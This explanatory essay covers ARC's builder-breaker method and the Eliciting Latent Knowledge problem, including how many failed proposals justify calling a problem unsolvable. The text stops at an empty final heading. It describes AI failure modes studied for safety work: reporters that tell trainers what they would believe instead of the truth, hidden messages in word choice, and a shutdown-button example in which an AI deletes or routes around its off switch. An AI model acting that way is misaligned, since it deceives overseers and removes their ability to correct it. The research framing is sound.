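# Judging whether a worst-case alignment problem is unsolvable after repeated counterexamples

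## The builder-breaker game and what "unsolvable" means

The builder-breaker game is a research method in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. A builder proposes a method for training a safe system, and a breaker looks for a counterexample, which is a situation in which the method fails. A counterexample counts however unlikely it is, as long as it is consistent and could occur. When the breaker finds one, the builder has to propose something else. One researcher often plays both roles.

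The Alignment Research Center (ARC) set out the game in its December 2021 report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report's problem, known as ELK, is how to train an AI to tell its trainers what it knows, including facts they cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu worked through a series of proposals and found none that they could show would work in every situation, but they did not conclude that the problem is impossible. Paul Christiano, who had described the method in an earlier essay, thought there was about an even chance that a solution exists.

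Anyone who plays the game for long accumulates failed proposals and has to decide what they show. The problem may be impossible, or it may only be hard. Every proposal so far may have come from one family of approaches that cannot work, or the problem may be worded too loosely to have an answer. These possibilities look much the same to the player.

### The SmartVault

Christiano and his co-authors introduce ELK through an imaginary security system called the SmartVault, a building that holds a diamond and has a camera and many actuators. Operating the actuators in the right order can stop a robbery. The owner can watch the camera but cannot operate the actuators well enough to stop a skilled thief, so an AI operates them. The AI relies on a predictor, a learned model that takes in the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs the footage to expect if the SmartVault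 carries out those actions. People judge which predicted footage looks good, another model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions whose predicted footage scores best.

Footage can look good even when the diamond is gone. A sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. The search selects for good-looking footage, so it can't distinguish plans that protect the diamond from plans that only appear to. More cameras would help for a while, but ARC did not want to rely on them, partly because a sufficiently sophisticated plan could get around them too, and partly because the owner would always have to keep adding safeguards to stay ahead of their own security system.

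To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal computation, and this representation is the latent knowledge. ARC proposes attaching a reporter, an extra part of the network that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" If the reporter answers truthfully, the owner can reject every plan that gets a "no", even without understanding how the theft would have worked.

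The reporter's trainers can only supply answers in cases they understand. The obvious first proposal is therefore to train the reporter on easy cases, where a weak AI controls the actuators and any tampering is plainly visible, and hope that it keeps answering truthfully in hard ones. Two very different reporters would do well in that training.

ARC describes them by supposing that the predictor and the humans each model the world with a Bayes net, a graph of variables in which some depend probabilistically on others. The humans' net might have one variable for the diamond's whereabouts, with values like "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. The direct translator finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and answers with the human category that matches its position. The human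 simulator uses only the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Situation | Where the diamond is | What a human viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day, in training | In the room | In the room | "In the room" | "In the room" |
| Clumsy tampering, in training | Gone | Gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| Skilled tampering, after training | Gone | In the room | "Gone" | "In the room" |

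The translator and the simulator give the same answers wherever there is training data. Let H(x) be the answer a human gives in situation x, T(x) the translator's answer and S(x) the simulator's. The training labels are the values of H. By construction, S(x) = H(x) for every x. The humans are right on the training cases, so T(x) = H(x) there too. Both reporters therefore have the same loss, the measure of error that training reduces, and the data don't favor either one. If the humans get even one training case wrong, the simulator has the lower loss because it copies the mistake and the translator doesn't. ARC set labelling errors aside for most of the report because it considered the problem hard enough without them.

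Many rules fit any finite set of examples, but most of the odd ones are no threat. ARC's example is a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, in which case it says "banana". Ordinary regularisation, which pushes training towards simpler solutions, would probably rule that out. The human simulator is harder to dismiss because, in a sense, it correctly describes where the labels came from. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (August 2026), a paper on training language models to behave as though under stronger oversight, still uses ARC's two reporters to explain the problem of latent knowledge.

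### The rules of the game

The SmartVault story is already one round of the game. Christiano and colleagues break a round into five steps:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy. Here, it is to train on questions that humans can answer with confidence.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, a possible world in which the strategy might fail. Here, the predictor and the humans think in different Bayes nets.
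3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that world. Here, it is the direct translator.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead. Here, it is the human simulator.
5. The builder may argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible, by pressing for details until an inconsistency shows, or by arguing that the strategy would produce the good reporter after all.

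If the builder wins the argument in step 5, the breaker looks for a new test case. If the breaker wins, the builder needs a new strategy. Builders usually start with a vague idea that could cover many strategies, and the breaker tries to defeat them all at once. The builder adds detail only if that fails. Both sides may stay informal as long as they could be precise if asked, much as a mathematician leaves a routine step out of a proof.

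Christiano gave a looser account of his own practice in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. He starts with a story in which an AI trained with the best current techniques tries to kill everyone, reduces the story to its simplest working parts, and designs an algorithm for that case alone. Then, in principle, he looks for one algorithm that handles all the cases collected so far, though he said this step was mostly a formality at the time. His stories typically include a few lines of pseudocode that a network might have learned to run, a description of the world it runs in, and an assumption about how training works that is consistent with current knowledge. So the "worlds" in this game include facts about learning algorithms. In the SmartVault round, the human simulator counts as a counterexample because training might produce it, even though nobody shows that it would.

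For a wrong answer to count as a failure, the breaker has to argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is unambiguously wrong, and that the model knows it is wrong. A robber who steals the diamond and leaves a fake makes a clear case. If the robber instead replaced the diamond's carbon atoms one by one over many years, the case would be unclear, because people could reasonably disagree about whether the diamond was still there. ARC calls the problem with this restriction "narrow" ELK.

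The builder is also limited in what it can propose. The trained system has to run in about the same time as an ordinary one, must need a similar amount of computation to train, and should do its original job about as well. For example, a proposal in which AI assistants teach the humans everything the predictor has learned might work with unlimited computing, but ARC rejects it because the teaching could require far more computation than training the predictor did.

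Rules of this kind together make up a formulation, an exact statement of which methods are allowed, which situations they must cover, what information and computing they may use, and what counts as success. A verdict of "unsolvable" applies to a particular formulation. Relaxing the computing limit, or letting the builder assume something about how networks learn, creates a different problem that may have a different answer.

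### Why the worst case

A method meets the worst-case standard if it works in every possible situation, however improbable. *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, an essay about the game, interprets ARC's rules as allowing any counterexample. Christiano would agree that this standard seems strange for most engineering. In the comments on his *My research methodology* (2021), he wrote that if asked whether one should be able to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, his gut response would be to wonder why that should be possible.

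He defends the standard in alignment partly because a strategy that works for human-level AI may fail soon afterwards, for example if it depends on the AI being unable to outwit people. The failure may come with little warning and leave no time to develop a replacement. A strategy that works whatever the model has learned would avoid that risk. He also argues that the worst case may be easier to study. Coming up with one story about how an algorithm could fail takes less effort than finding out how it behaves in practice, and the story can be simple or extreme, since the algorithm has to work even in those cases. Researchers can also begin before they know what future systems will look like.

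None of this shows that the standard is attainable. Christiano's hope rests on an intuition that an AI which deceives its makers and resists correction results from an avoidable mistake. He compared it with a program that unzips a malicious file and starts sending the user's keystrokes to a stranger. Careless code often fails this way, but careful code should rule it out. One commenter objected that nobody can yet write down what the careful code would be for AI, which seems a fair reply. An intuition that a failure is avoidable is some evidence, but much weaker than an example of avoiding it. Christiano told Filan that others expected "years of you going around in circles until eventually you give up", and he himself allowed that the task "may just be an impossible task". He guessed at a 25–50% chance of finding an alignment strategy for which no one can tell a plausible failure story.

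### What "unsolvable" means

The logic is short. Write W(p, w) for "proposal p works in world w". Under the worst-case standard, a formulation is solvable if some proposal works in every world:

∃p ∀w W(p, w)

It is unsolvable if every allowed proposal fails in some world:

∀p ∃w ¬W(p, w)

A counterexample establishes ¬W(p, w) for one p and one w, and so refutes one proposal. Ten counterexamples to ten proposals prove the problem unsolvable only if there are no other proposals. If the builder can always write down another, no finite list of counterexamples to individual proposals is a proof. A breaker can rule out many proposals at once with a general counterexample, which is one construction that yields a counterexample for every proposal in a stated class, but the resulting proof covers only that class.

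A commenter under Christiano's essay pointed out that programming-language researchers already have a procedure for statements of this form. You pick a proposal and look for a world that breaks it. If there is none, the problem is solved. Otherwise, you add that world to a list, find a proposal that works in every world on the list, and repeat. If at any point no allowed proposal works in every world on the list, the list proves that the problem is unsolvable.

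People who play the game by hand can seldom be certain that no world breaks a proposal, or that no proposal survives every world. In the first case, they have to settle for being unable to think of a world that breaks it. Christiano accepts this standard and aims for an algorithm for which he cannot come up with a plausible failure story. He told a commenter that the difference between finding no such story and there being none would start to matter only once he had such an algorithm, which he thought was a long way off. In the second case, it is just as tempting to treat "we cannot think of a proposal that survives all of these counterexamples" as "there is no such proposal", but the first claim is much weaker.

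An example with two proposals and two worlds shows how much depends on the order of "every" and "some".

| | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | fails | works |
| Proposal B | works | fails |

Suppose A and B are the only proposals allowed. A fails in World 1 and B fails in World 2, so the formulation is unsolvable. The other proposal would work in each case, but the builder has to choose before finding out which world it is.

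Now suppose a signal shows which world one is in. The builder can propose running B when the signal indicates World 1 and A when it indicates World 2, which works in both. The worlds and the two original methods are the same, but the formulation now allows four proposals instead of two, one for each way of matching A or B to the two readings. Only the one above succeeds.

In general, a signal that fully identifies the world replaces the original requirement with a weaker one, that every world has some proposal that works there:

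∀w ∃p W(p, w)

Choosing a proposal according to which world we are in fails only if there is a single world in which every allowed proposal fails. So a builder whose proposals have all failed, each in its own way, should ask what distinguishes the worlds in which they failed and whether anyone could detect it. If they all failed in the same world, detecting that world would not help.

Breakers therefore have good reason to try to combine their counterexamples. In ARC's report, for example, one penalty on bad reporters fails when the predictor's Bayes net is very big, and another fails when the net is simple to describe. A net can be both, so one net can defeat both penalties. A single situation that defeats every known proposal is a hard case. If Christiano and his co-authors could not solve ELK, one outcome they hoped for was a hard case stark enough to undermine the intuition that ELK ought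 to be possible. Even a hard case doesn't prove that a problem is unsolvable, because an allowed proposal that no one has thought of yet might handle it.

### Four verdicts

A run of failures may support any of four conclusions, and they call for different evidence.

The problem may be impossible as stated, meaning that every allowed proposal has a counterexample. Showing this takes an argument that covers proposals nobody has made yet. Even when the problem is impossible as stated, that can matter less than it sounds, as with the two proposals above, where one extra piece of information reversed the result. So when all his algorithms look doomed, Christiano checks whether the failure stories contradict anything known about the world. If they do, he may add an assumption that excludes them and continue with the amended problem.

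The problem may instead be impossible for only one class of methods. The closest thing to an established result about ELK is of this type. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the AI's behaviour is certain to produce an honest AI, even with perfect feedback in training. The proof doesn't cover strategies that examine a model's internal workings. ARC had already turned to some of these in 2021, because reporters that behave the same way in training can still differ internally.

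A problem can also be solvable but hard. Until the builder finds the solution, the failures can look exactly like those on an impossible problem. Christiano compares this case to P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. He wrote that worst-case alignment could be that hard, though he thinks such cases are surprisingly rare. In his experience, most problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science end either in a solution or in a clear picture of why there is none.

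Finally, the statement of the problem may be too vague to have an answer. Christiano calls his own statement "incredibly imprecise", since it does not settle what counts as a plausible story or which facts about the world an algorithm may rely on. The ELK report does not formally define knowledge, and its authors did not expect a definition until someone solves the problem. They argue that the failures so far have been so blatant that no reasonable definition would rescue the proposals. That argument works well for individual counterexamples, but a claim of impossibility covers every allowed proposal, so it needs a precise definition of which proposals are allowed. Friedl and colleagues had to define honesty and a training strategy formally before they could prove anything. But the vagueness may be temporary, and Christiano points to early cryptography, where researchers told informal stories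 about how someone might learn a secret and only gradually arrived at exact definitions of security.

Because a failed search can end in any of these ways, Christiano does not treat a solution as the only good result. In *My research methodology*, he writes that when he has many stories about how particular algorithms fail, and no new algorithms, he tries to generalise the stories into an account of why alignment could be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition" and hopes such an account would expose the basic difficulty, for instance by showing which extra assumptions about the world any working method would need.

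Another commenter on the essay quoted advice from Nancy Lynch, a computer scientist known for impossibility proofs about distributed systems. She and her colleagues often worked on both an impossibility proof and an algorithm for the same task, switching whenever they got stuck. She advised against working only on the proof, since the task might turn out to be possible.

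## Checking and sorting the counterexamples

Before drawing conclusions from repeated failures, a researcher needs to check that each failure is real, because a counterexample that describes an impossible situation refutes nothing. The researcher also needs to count the different reasons for failure, because ten proposals that all fail for the same reason may show little more than the first one did.

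### Adding detail

A counterexample usually starts as a rough story, and one tests it by filling in the details. Christiano shows how in *My research methodology*, with a story much like the SmartVault's, in which an AI finds a plan that fakes the footage people rate. One detail is how the plan would fool people. Perhaps it opens a security hole by changing some configuration files, and sends an innocent-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. Another detail is what the AI would gain. If its job was to design a computing cluster, it might corrupt the benchmarks that measure the cluster's performance.

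Details like these may reveal that the story contradicts itself or something known about the world, in which case the counterexample fails. They may instead reveal that the story is possible but depends on some odd fact, which the researcher can rule out by assumption. If neither happens, the counterexample counts. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, asked in the comments how compelling a story has to be before Christiano goes back to looking for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he has a low bar and treats a story as "basically plausible until proven implausible".

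The breaker only has to describe details that could affect whether a training strategy works. Christiano and colleagues point out that the identity of the president in 2024 has no plausible bearing on this, so the breaker can leave it open, but the inner workings of the predictor do matter. ARC doesn't expect a real network to be one tidy Bayes net, but a network could work that way, so a strategy that fails on a Bayes net has failed. If the breaker tries to make a vague counterexample precise and can't, ARC takes it as a sign that its intuitions have gone further than the argument supports.

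This test is weaker than the one theoretical computer scientists use. A theorist who claims that an algorithm runs slowly on some graph can write down every vertex and edge. Christiano concedes that nobody can specify a story about the world that completely, and that theorists therefore have a better-grounded sense than he does of what counts as a hard case.

### A counterexample that broke and came back

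Christiano's best illustration of the test is his case against imitative generalization, a proposal for handling AI models that people can't understand. Ordinary training looks for whatever model best predicts the data. Imitative generalization searches only among models that a person could use, perhaps with help from AI assistants. It looks for one that the person finds plausible and that lets them predict the data well. The hope is that someone using such a model could predict the camera footage and also work out whether the camera had been hacked.

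In Christiano's failure story, the model that predicts best is a simulation of the world at the level of atoms. The footage is easy to read off the simulation, for example by finding the atoms that store the video file. The trouble comes from how the search scores models. Let P(M) be how probable the person finds a model M, and let P(D | M) be the probability that M gives to the data D. The search then maximises something like

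log P(M) + log P(D | M)

Adding a statement to M about which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond doesn't make the data easier to predict, because M could already predict them from the atoms. The second term therefore stays the same. The first term cannot rise, since a longer list of claims is never more probable than a shorter list it contains. Including the statement therefore can't improve the score that the search maximizes, and the person ends up with a model that predicts the footage perfectly but contains nothing about diamonds.

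Christiano examined this story and found it impossible. The computer running the simulation is part of the world it has to simulate, and no computer can simulate in full atomic detail a situation that includes itself.

But the argument still worked without a complete simulation, because it needed only a model that predicts the footage without using the concepts people care about. The AI must model some parts of the world in a rough, high-level way, but its concepts can still be lower-level than people's, or simply alien to them, so the same difficulty returns. Christiano thought further checking might turn up another contradiction, but judged that the repaired story could probably happen.

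When part of a counterexample fails, the breaker should check whether the argument depended on that part. If it didn't, the repaired version still defeats the proposal. If it did, the builder has learned something about the world that a new proposal could use.

### Better training data

ARC's report on ELK records a longer series of proposals and counterexamples. The series begins with the SmartVault round, in which the human simulator was the counterexample to training on easy questions. The next three proposals are attempts to improve the labels.

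In one training strategy, a trusted person operates the SmartVault and tries to fool the people watching. The operator, who knows what really happened, supplies the labels. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, but an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. A reporter that copies the observer then gives a wrong answer in training, while the direct translator gives the right one.

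The breaker responds with a reporter that uses the same concepts as the observer but reasons better with them, and so checks all hundred flaws. The counterexample first assumes perfect reasoning, which would take an unrealistic amount of computing, so ARC weakens it to the best reasoning the reporter can do. The weaker version still works. If the predictor correctly predicted that the footage would look normal, it must have detected the flaw, and then the reporter can detect it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the direct translator also gets the question wrong. The two reporters give different answers only after training, when the SmartVault might use an attack based on physics that no human knows, such as a quirk of transistors that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless.

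If the problem is that humans don't know enough, the builder can try to teach them. The next proposal uses AI assistants as teachers. ARC grants that the assistants are safe and honest, but rejects the proposal because of the computing it could need. For example, a system that could explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more computing to train than AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. People may therefore never catch up with the predictor within the computing limit, and a reporter that simulates these better-informed people would pass the training. The builder could reply that groups of people can learn anything a network can with a similar amount of computing, but ARC didn't see how to argue for that.

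The last proposal in this group uses imitative generalization to find the best model of the world and has people adopt it. Christiano had already found the counterexample, which is that the best model may contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict the footage but couldn't label anything else. ARC thought there might still be a way forward. It compared the situation to aliens handing us the code of the simulation we live in, along with the program that turns it into video. Finding our own world in the code might take much less time than writing the code. But ARC couldn't describe how people would recognise the right correspondence for any model they might receive, which left ARC "back to square one".

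### Penalties on bad reporters

ARC then turned from the data to regularization, which here means adding a penalty to the training loss. The two reporters do equally well on the training questions, so the builder needs a penalty that is larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator.

One candidate is complexity, but with a large enough predictor, the translator is more complex than the simulator. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think, and its size depends only on that model. The translator needs only a dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, but that dictionary can grow as the predictor's model gets larger and stranger.

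Another option is to penalize computing time. The simulator has to work through the human model's reasoning to answer each question, whereas the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor has already done. This advantage might even grow with the predictor, because the world contains puzzles, such as encrypted messages, that keep the simulator from reasoning perfectly in a fixed amount of time. If it could, a large enough predictor would again make the translator slower than the simulator. The breaker replies that a puzzle too hard for the simulator may also be too hard for the translator, in which case it doesn't help to separate them. ARC considered this counterexample weaker than the earlier ones, and left open the possibility that a clever choice of training questions would give the translator a real advantage.

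The next penalty depends on how much of the predictor's computation must run before a reporter can answer. Suppose a robber puts up a fake screen, steals the diamond, and later the screen rips. The translator can report the theft as soon as the predictor has computed that it happens, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has computed whether people will ever notice. The breaker responds by changing the order of events. A robber first rigs the camera to keep showing a diamond whatever happens, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. The predictor now computes what people will believe before it computes whether the diamond is gone. The fastest reporter says "the diamond is safe" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so.

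ARC also considered penalising reporters that would work with many predictors. The translator reads particular parts of one predictor and would produce gibberish if someone rearranged them, but the simulator needs only the actions and the footage. The breaker adds a check to the simulator, so that it answers normally with the expected predictor and outputs nonsense with any other. The simulator then has to store a description of the predictor, which adds little complexity if the predictor is simple to describe.

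The last penalty is for inconsistency. If people see two nearly identical situations, one with obvious tampering and the other without, they may distrust a reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious one. The breaker proposes a reporter that keeps its answers consistent wherever people might check. ARC suspected that some such strategy always exists and that in some possible worlds it would take little computation, but admitted the argument was "very far from watertight".

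### How many failures is that?

| Proposal | What the breaker assumed | The bad reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Train on easy questions | The predictor and people model the world differently | Human simulator |
| Use an operator's labels | The reporter can reason well with human concepts | The simulator, reasoning better |
| Give people AI assistants | Explaining can cost far more than predicting | The simulator, with better-informed people |
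| Adopt the best world model | That model may lack human concepts | Labels run out, and the simulator returns |
| Penalise complexity | The predictor's model can be very large | Human simulator |
| Penalise computing time | Training questions may not be hard enough | Human simulator |
| Penalise waiting for later results | What people will believe can be settled before the truth | A reporter that accepts either |
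| Penalise working with many predictors | The large model may have a short description | The simulator, with a check added |
| Penalise inconsistency | Looking consistent may be cheap | A simulator that keeps its story straight |

Nine proposals failed, almost all of them because of the human simulator or a close variant of it. Counting by bad reporter therefore gives one main failure and a few variants. But in every round after the first counterexample, the breaker had to change the reporter or assume something more about the world, so counting by assumptions gives a number closer to nine.

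The four proposals about data should count as roughly one failure, because some reporter could simulate whatever process produces the labels and get every label right. Improving the labels changes what the reporter has to simulate, but simulating them is harmless only if the labellers end up knowing everything relevant that the predictor knows. Because of the cost argument, the builder can't assume that they will. A fifth way to improve the labels would probably fail in the same way and add little to the count. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about training on behaviour later formalised part of this argument.

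The penalties are harder to group. All of them fail because the simulator can be made to get a lower penalty than the translator, but they measure different things and fail for different reasons. One predictor might still defeat several of them at once if it were both huge and easy to describe. An atom-by-atom model of physics seems to be both, but this needs checking. A good predictor would also need information about which arrangements of atoms make up people, including all its information about human psychology, and that takes a long description. ARC doubted that this would rescue the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, but didn't regard the question as settled.

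A practical way to decide whether a failure is new is to apply an old counterexample, unchanged, to the new proposal. If it still works, the proposal adds nothing to the list of distinct failures. If the breaker has to assume something more, the new assumption is worth recording, even when the bad reporter looks familiar.

### The contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied a similar rule to proposals from the public. Its *Prizes for ELK proposals* listed nine features of a difficult world, most of them from the report. Entrants had to propose a strategy that would work in a world with all nine, or argue that some of the features were impossible or couldn't occur together, so an entry won a prize if the breaker "would need to specify something new" to defeat it. ARC offered $5,000 for meeting this standard and up to $50,000 for an idea that was new to it and either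 very promising or hard to break. Later entries also had to deal with any counterexamples ARC had already posted in the comments.

The list had already grown in this way before the contest. Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* discusses suggestions based on two hopes, that extra sensors or experiments would reveal any tampering and that hidden tampering would resemble visible tampering. The contest's list rules out both by allowing for tampering that no later action can expose, for example because the cameras now show a convincing simulation, and for hidden tampering that has nothing recognisable in common with the visible kind.

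In the first round, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people. Its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports a total of $70,000 awarded to eight people but lists only seven. *ELK prize results* gives the final totals as 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for $274,000 in all. Nobody won $50,000. ARC was pleased with the quality of the entries but found that most explored approaches it had already considered, and said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

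Those 197 proposals therefore don't amount to 197 separate failures. The Alignment Research Center grouped about 90% of them by the counterexamples that defeat them, in nine main families and seven further groups. Some of the families show how the rule worked in practice:

- When a theft leaves the footage unchanged, the translator's answers change and the simulator's don't, so some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A bad reporter can vary its answers at random by using the predictor's internal state to pick one of the situations that fit the footage. ARC had already listed this counterexample, so the best of these entries received honourable mentions.
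- Other entrants proposed rewarding a reporter whose answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. A bad reporter could pass hidden information in its choice of words. ARC thought such channels were always available and gave only honourable mentions to entries that this defeats. Some entrants closed the channel by restricting the possible answers and checking them for consistency. To beat these, the breaker had to assume that the reporter could hide information in facts nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes.
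- Several entries penalised reporters for looking at too much of the predictor. When a reporter can choose where to look, the counterexample is nearly the one about people's beliefs being settled before the truth. ARC wrote that the two had an identical structure without technically being the same, and was unsure whether such entries deserved a prize.
- Some entrants suggested training reporters for a series of gradually more capable predictors, hoping that an honest reporter would stay honest through small changes. This needed quite a different counterexample. The predictor might acquire a second, unrelated way of modelling the world. The translator would then need a whole new dictionary, and it could be simpler to use the human simulator for that part.

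The third family shows that counting failures takes judgement, because two counterexamples can share a structure but differ in detail. ARC also admitted that its standards had shifted somewhat between the two halves of the contest.

A count of counterexamples can also go wrong when one of them targets a misreading of the proposal. In an exchange under the results, one entrant argued that ARC's counterexample didn't apply to his proposal. He wanted to train a model to work backwards from a question and its answer to the predictor's internal state, then use it to find the answer that best explained that state. ARC had filed this under helping a second AI, where the problem is hidden messages, but the entrant pointed out that his model would gain nothing from them because it scored best by matching the true distribution. ARC's representative replied that he might have misunderstood the idea,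 wrote out his reading of it, and gave a different counterexample to that reading. The entrant then described the proposal more exactly, with the predictor's state as the training target rather than people's answers. It helps for the two sides to agree on the proposal in writing before looking for counterexamples.

### Patch resistance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, used the term "patch-resistant" for problems where one failure keeps replacing another. *Patch resistance*, a page on Arbital, the online encyclopaedia he helped to found, applies the term to a difficulty if the speaker thinks most simple fixes will "just regenerate it somewhere else". The page explicitly states that this doesn't mean the problem is unsolvable.

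One of its examples is a shutdown button. The developers write a shutdown function, and the AI deletes it because it can better achieve its goals by running. They penalise deletion, so the AI writes a function that restarts it after shutdown. They penalise running after a shutdown, so the AI builds another system to carry on its work while it is technically off. Almost any goal gives the AI a reason to continue its work, and when the developers block one way of doing so, the next-best way is likely to be very similar.

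In the other example, an AI whose job is to make people smile proposes pinning their lips into place. When the developers redefine the goal as the brain states that go with smiling, it proposes heroin. When they rule out artificial drugs, it proposes altering people's genes so that their brains produce opiates. Each definition fails because it is simpler than what people mean by a good outcome. The outcome that scores highest on a simple definition will almost certainly be bad.

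ELK fits this pattern to some extent. Each fix changes what training rewards, and often another nearby reporter can earn the reward without being honest. For example, some contest entrants proposed detecting simulators by checking whether a reporter was easy to convert into a predictor of human behaviour. The breaker replied with a scrambled simulator that is hard to convert into anything. Two other entries tried to repair the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors by also penalising reporters that could easily be adapted to work with many, but the same scrambling worked against them.

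Failures that share a source should count as one finding about that source. Patching the latest symptom gives little evidence about whether the source can be dealt with. A difficulty that resists patches may also disappear once someone finds the right idea. Arbital gives an example from an earlier period of AI, when researchers tried to represent everyday reasoning in logic. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake, which could also have set it off. Logical rules for this kept needing more exceptions. Causal models handle such cases compactly by treating burglars and earthquakes as possible causes of an alarm. Someone who had counted the failed rules might have decided that machines couldn't do this kind of reasoning, when the problem was the choice of logic.

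A comment on the Arbital page describes a similar experience in theoretical research generally, where many approaches to a hard problem look promising but each has at least one part, often exactly one, that doesn't quite work. The commenter advises studying that gap until one understands it, because the rest of the argument is often easy once the gap is closed. This gives a builder a reason to ask what the failed proposals have in common before trying to repair any one of them.

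### Moving or stuck

Some runs of counterexamples are getting somewhere and others are going round in circles. Several things help to tell them apart:

- **What the breaker has to assume.** If counterexamples need more and more special circumstances, the builder is ruling out the easier ways to fail. Most of ARC's later counterexamples needed more than the first. If the original counterexample defeats each new proposal unchanged, the run is stuck.
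- **What failed proposals achieve.** A penalty that favours the translator in some worlds is a partial result even if it fails in the worst one. ARC thought the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors looked promising in the apparently typical case where the reporter is much simpler than the predictor. Proposals that leave nothing behind for later ones to use are a bad sign.
- **How sure the breaker is.** The human simulator is a clean counterexample to training on easy questions. By the time ARC reached the penalty for inconsistency, it was offering a guess that a cheating strategy exists and is cheap. When the breaker can no longer spell out the failure, the builder has a reason to keep working on that proposal.
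- **Whether new people bring new ideas.** If outsiders keep arriving at approaches that have already failed, the known ideas may be close to used up, though it may only mean that everyone started from the same report.

By most of these signs, work on ELK was making progress at the end of 2021. Christiano and colleagues had at first thought the core of the problem was finding any training loss that favours the translator over the simulator. When they wrote the report, several of their techniques seemed to do that in the simplest version of the problem, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental difficulty. If there was one, they didn't think anyone had produced a counterexample that "cleanly captures it", and finding such a counterexample would itself have been major progress.

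The contest results were more mixed. Some entries forced the breaker to make new assumptions, but the heavy overlap among entries suggested that outsiders were mostly searching where ARC had already looked. Commenting on the results, Mark Xu, one of the report's three authors, said that about nine months of work had mostly ruled out a "simple trick", but that ARC hadn't hit "anything like a core obstruction". He still saw several approaches worth pursuing.

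The people doing the research made both judgements, and they had reason to be hopeful. The signs are also limited, because under the worst-case standard a narrow counterexample defeats a proposal just as a broad one does, and counterexamples could keep getting narrower without ever running out.

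## Working out how much a run of failures shows

Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how much a list of distinct failures should lower one's confidence that a problem is solvable. The calculation needs two numbers. The first, s, is the probability that the problem is solvable, judged before anyone has tried. The second, p, is the chance that a single attempt would succeed if the problem is solvable. In alignment, researchers can only guess at both, but rough guesses are enough to show which matters more.

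Suppose first that the attempts are independent. Once we know whether the problem is solvable, the result of one attempt then tells us nothing about the next. If the problem is solvable, each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^n. If it is unsolvable, they all fail for certain. The probability of starting with a solvable problem and then seeing n failures is s(1 − p)^n, and the probability of starting with an unsolvable one and seeing them is 1 − s. After n failures, the probability that the problem is solvable is the first of these divided by their sum:

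s(1 − p)^n / (s(1 − p)^n + 1 − s)

Suppose someone starts at even odds that a problem is solvable and thinks that, if it is, each attempt has an independent one in ten chance of success. Ten failures in a row then have a probability of 0.9^10, or about 0.35, if the problem is solvable, and 1 if it isn't. After ten failures, the probability that the problem is solvable falls from 50% to 0.35/1.35, or about 26%. If each attempt had only a one in a thousand chance, the same ten failures would lower the 50% by about a quarter of a percentage point.

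### Easy, hard or impossible

Nobody knows p in advance, so it makes sense to consider several values at once. Take three hypotheses and give each a probability of one third. The problem may be easy, with p = 0.1, or hard, with p = 0.005, or impossible, with p = 0. The same rule gives these results, in percent:

| Independent failures | Easy | Hard | Impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 |
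| 5 | 23 | 38 | 39 |
| 16 | 9 | 44 | 47 |
| 30 | 2 | 45 | 53 |
| 197 | 0 | 27 | 73 |

Thirty failures are enough to rule out "easy" for most purposes. They also make "hard" more probable than it was at the start, because thirty failures are almost as likely if the problem is hard as if it is impossible. Even after 197 failures, "hard" still has better than a one in four chance. It takes 22 failures to make "easy" ten times less probable than "impossible", but 460 to do the same for "hard". As a rule of thumb, this takes about 2.3/p failures, where p is the chance that a single attempt would succeed if the problem were easy or hard, respectively.

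The case for impossibility weakens further if we add a fourth hypothesis, "very hard", with p = 0.0001. If all four start at 25%, then after 197 failures "hard" is at 16%, while "very hard" and "impossible" are both at about 42%. For any number of failures, there is some p small enough that we can't use the failures to tell a solvable problem from an impossible one.

The answer therefore depends heavily on how small one thinks p might be. Consider two people who both start at 50% solvable. The first thinks that if the problem is solvable, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n failures, this person's probability that it is solvable is 1/(n + 2), which is 0.5% after 197. The second doesn't know even the order of magnitude of p, and spreads the probability evenly over the powers of ten from one in a million up to one. After 197 failures, this person still thinks the problem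 is about 37% likely to be solvable. The first person's starting view is hard to defend for a research problem, since it implies that half of all solvable problems would be solved by more than half of the attempts. Someone who concludes from a run of failures that a problem is impossible may be relying on a similar view without noticing.

### Failures that share a cause

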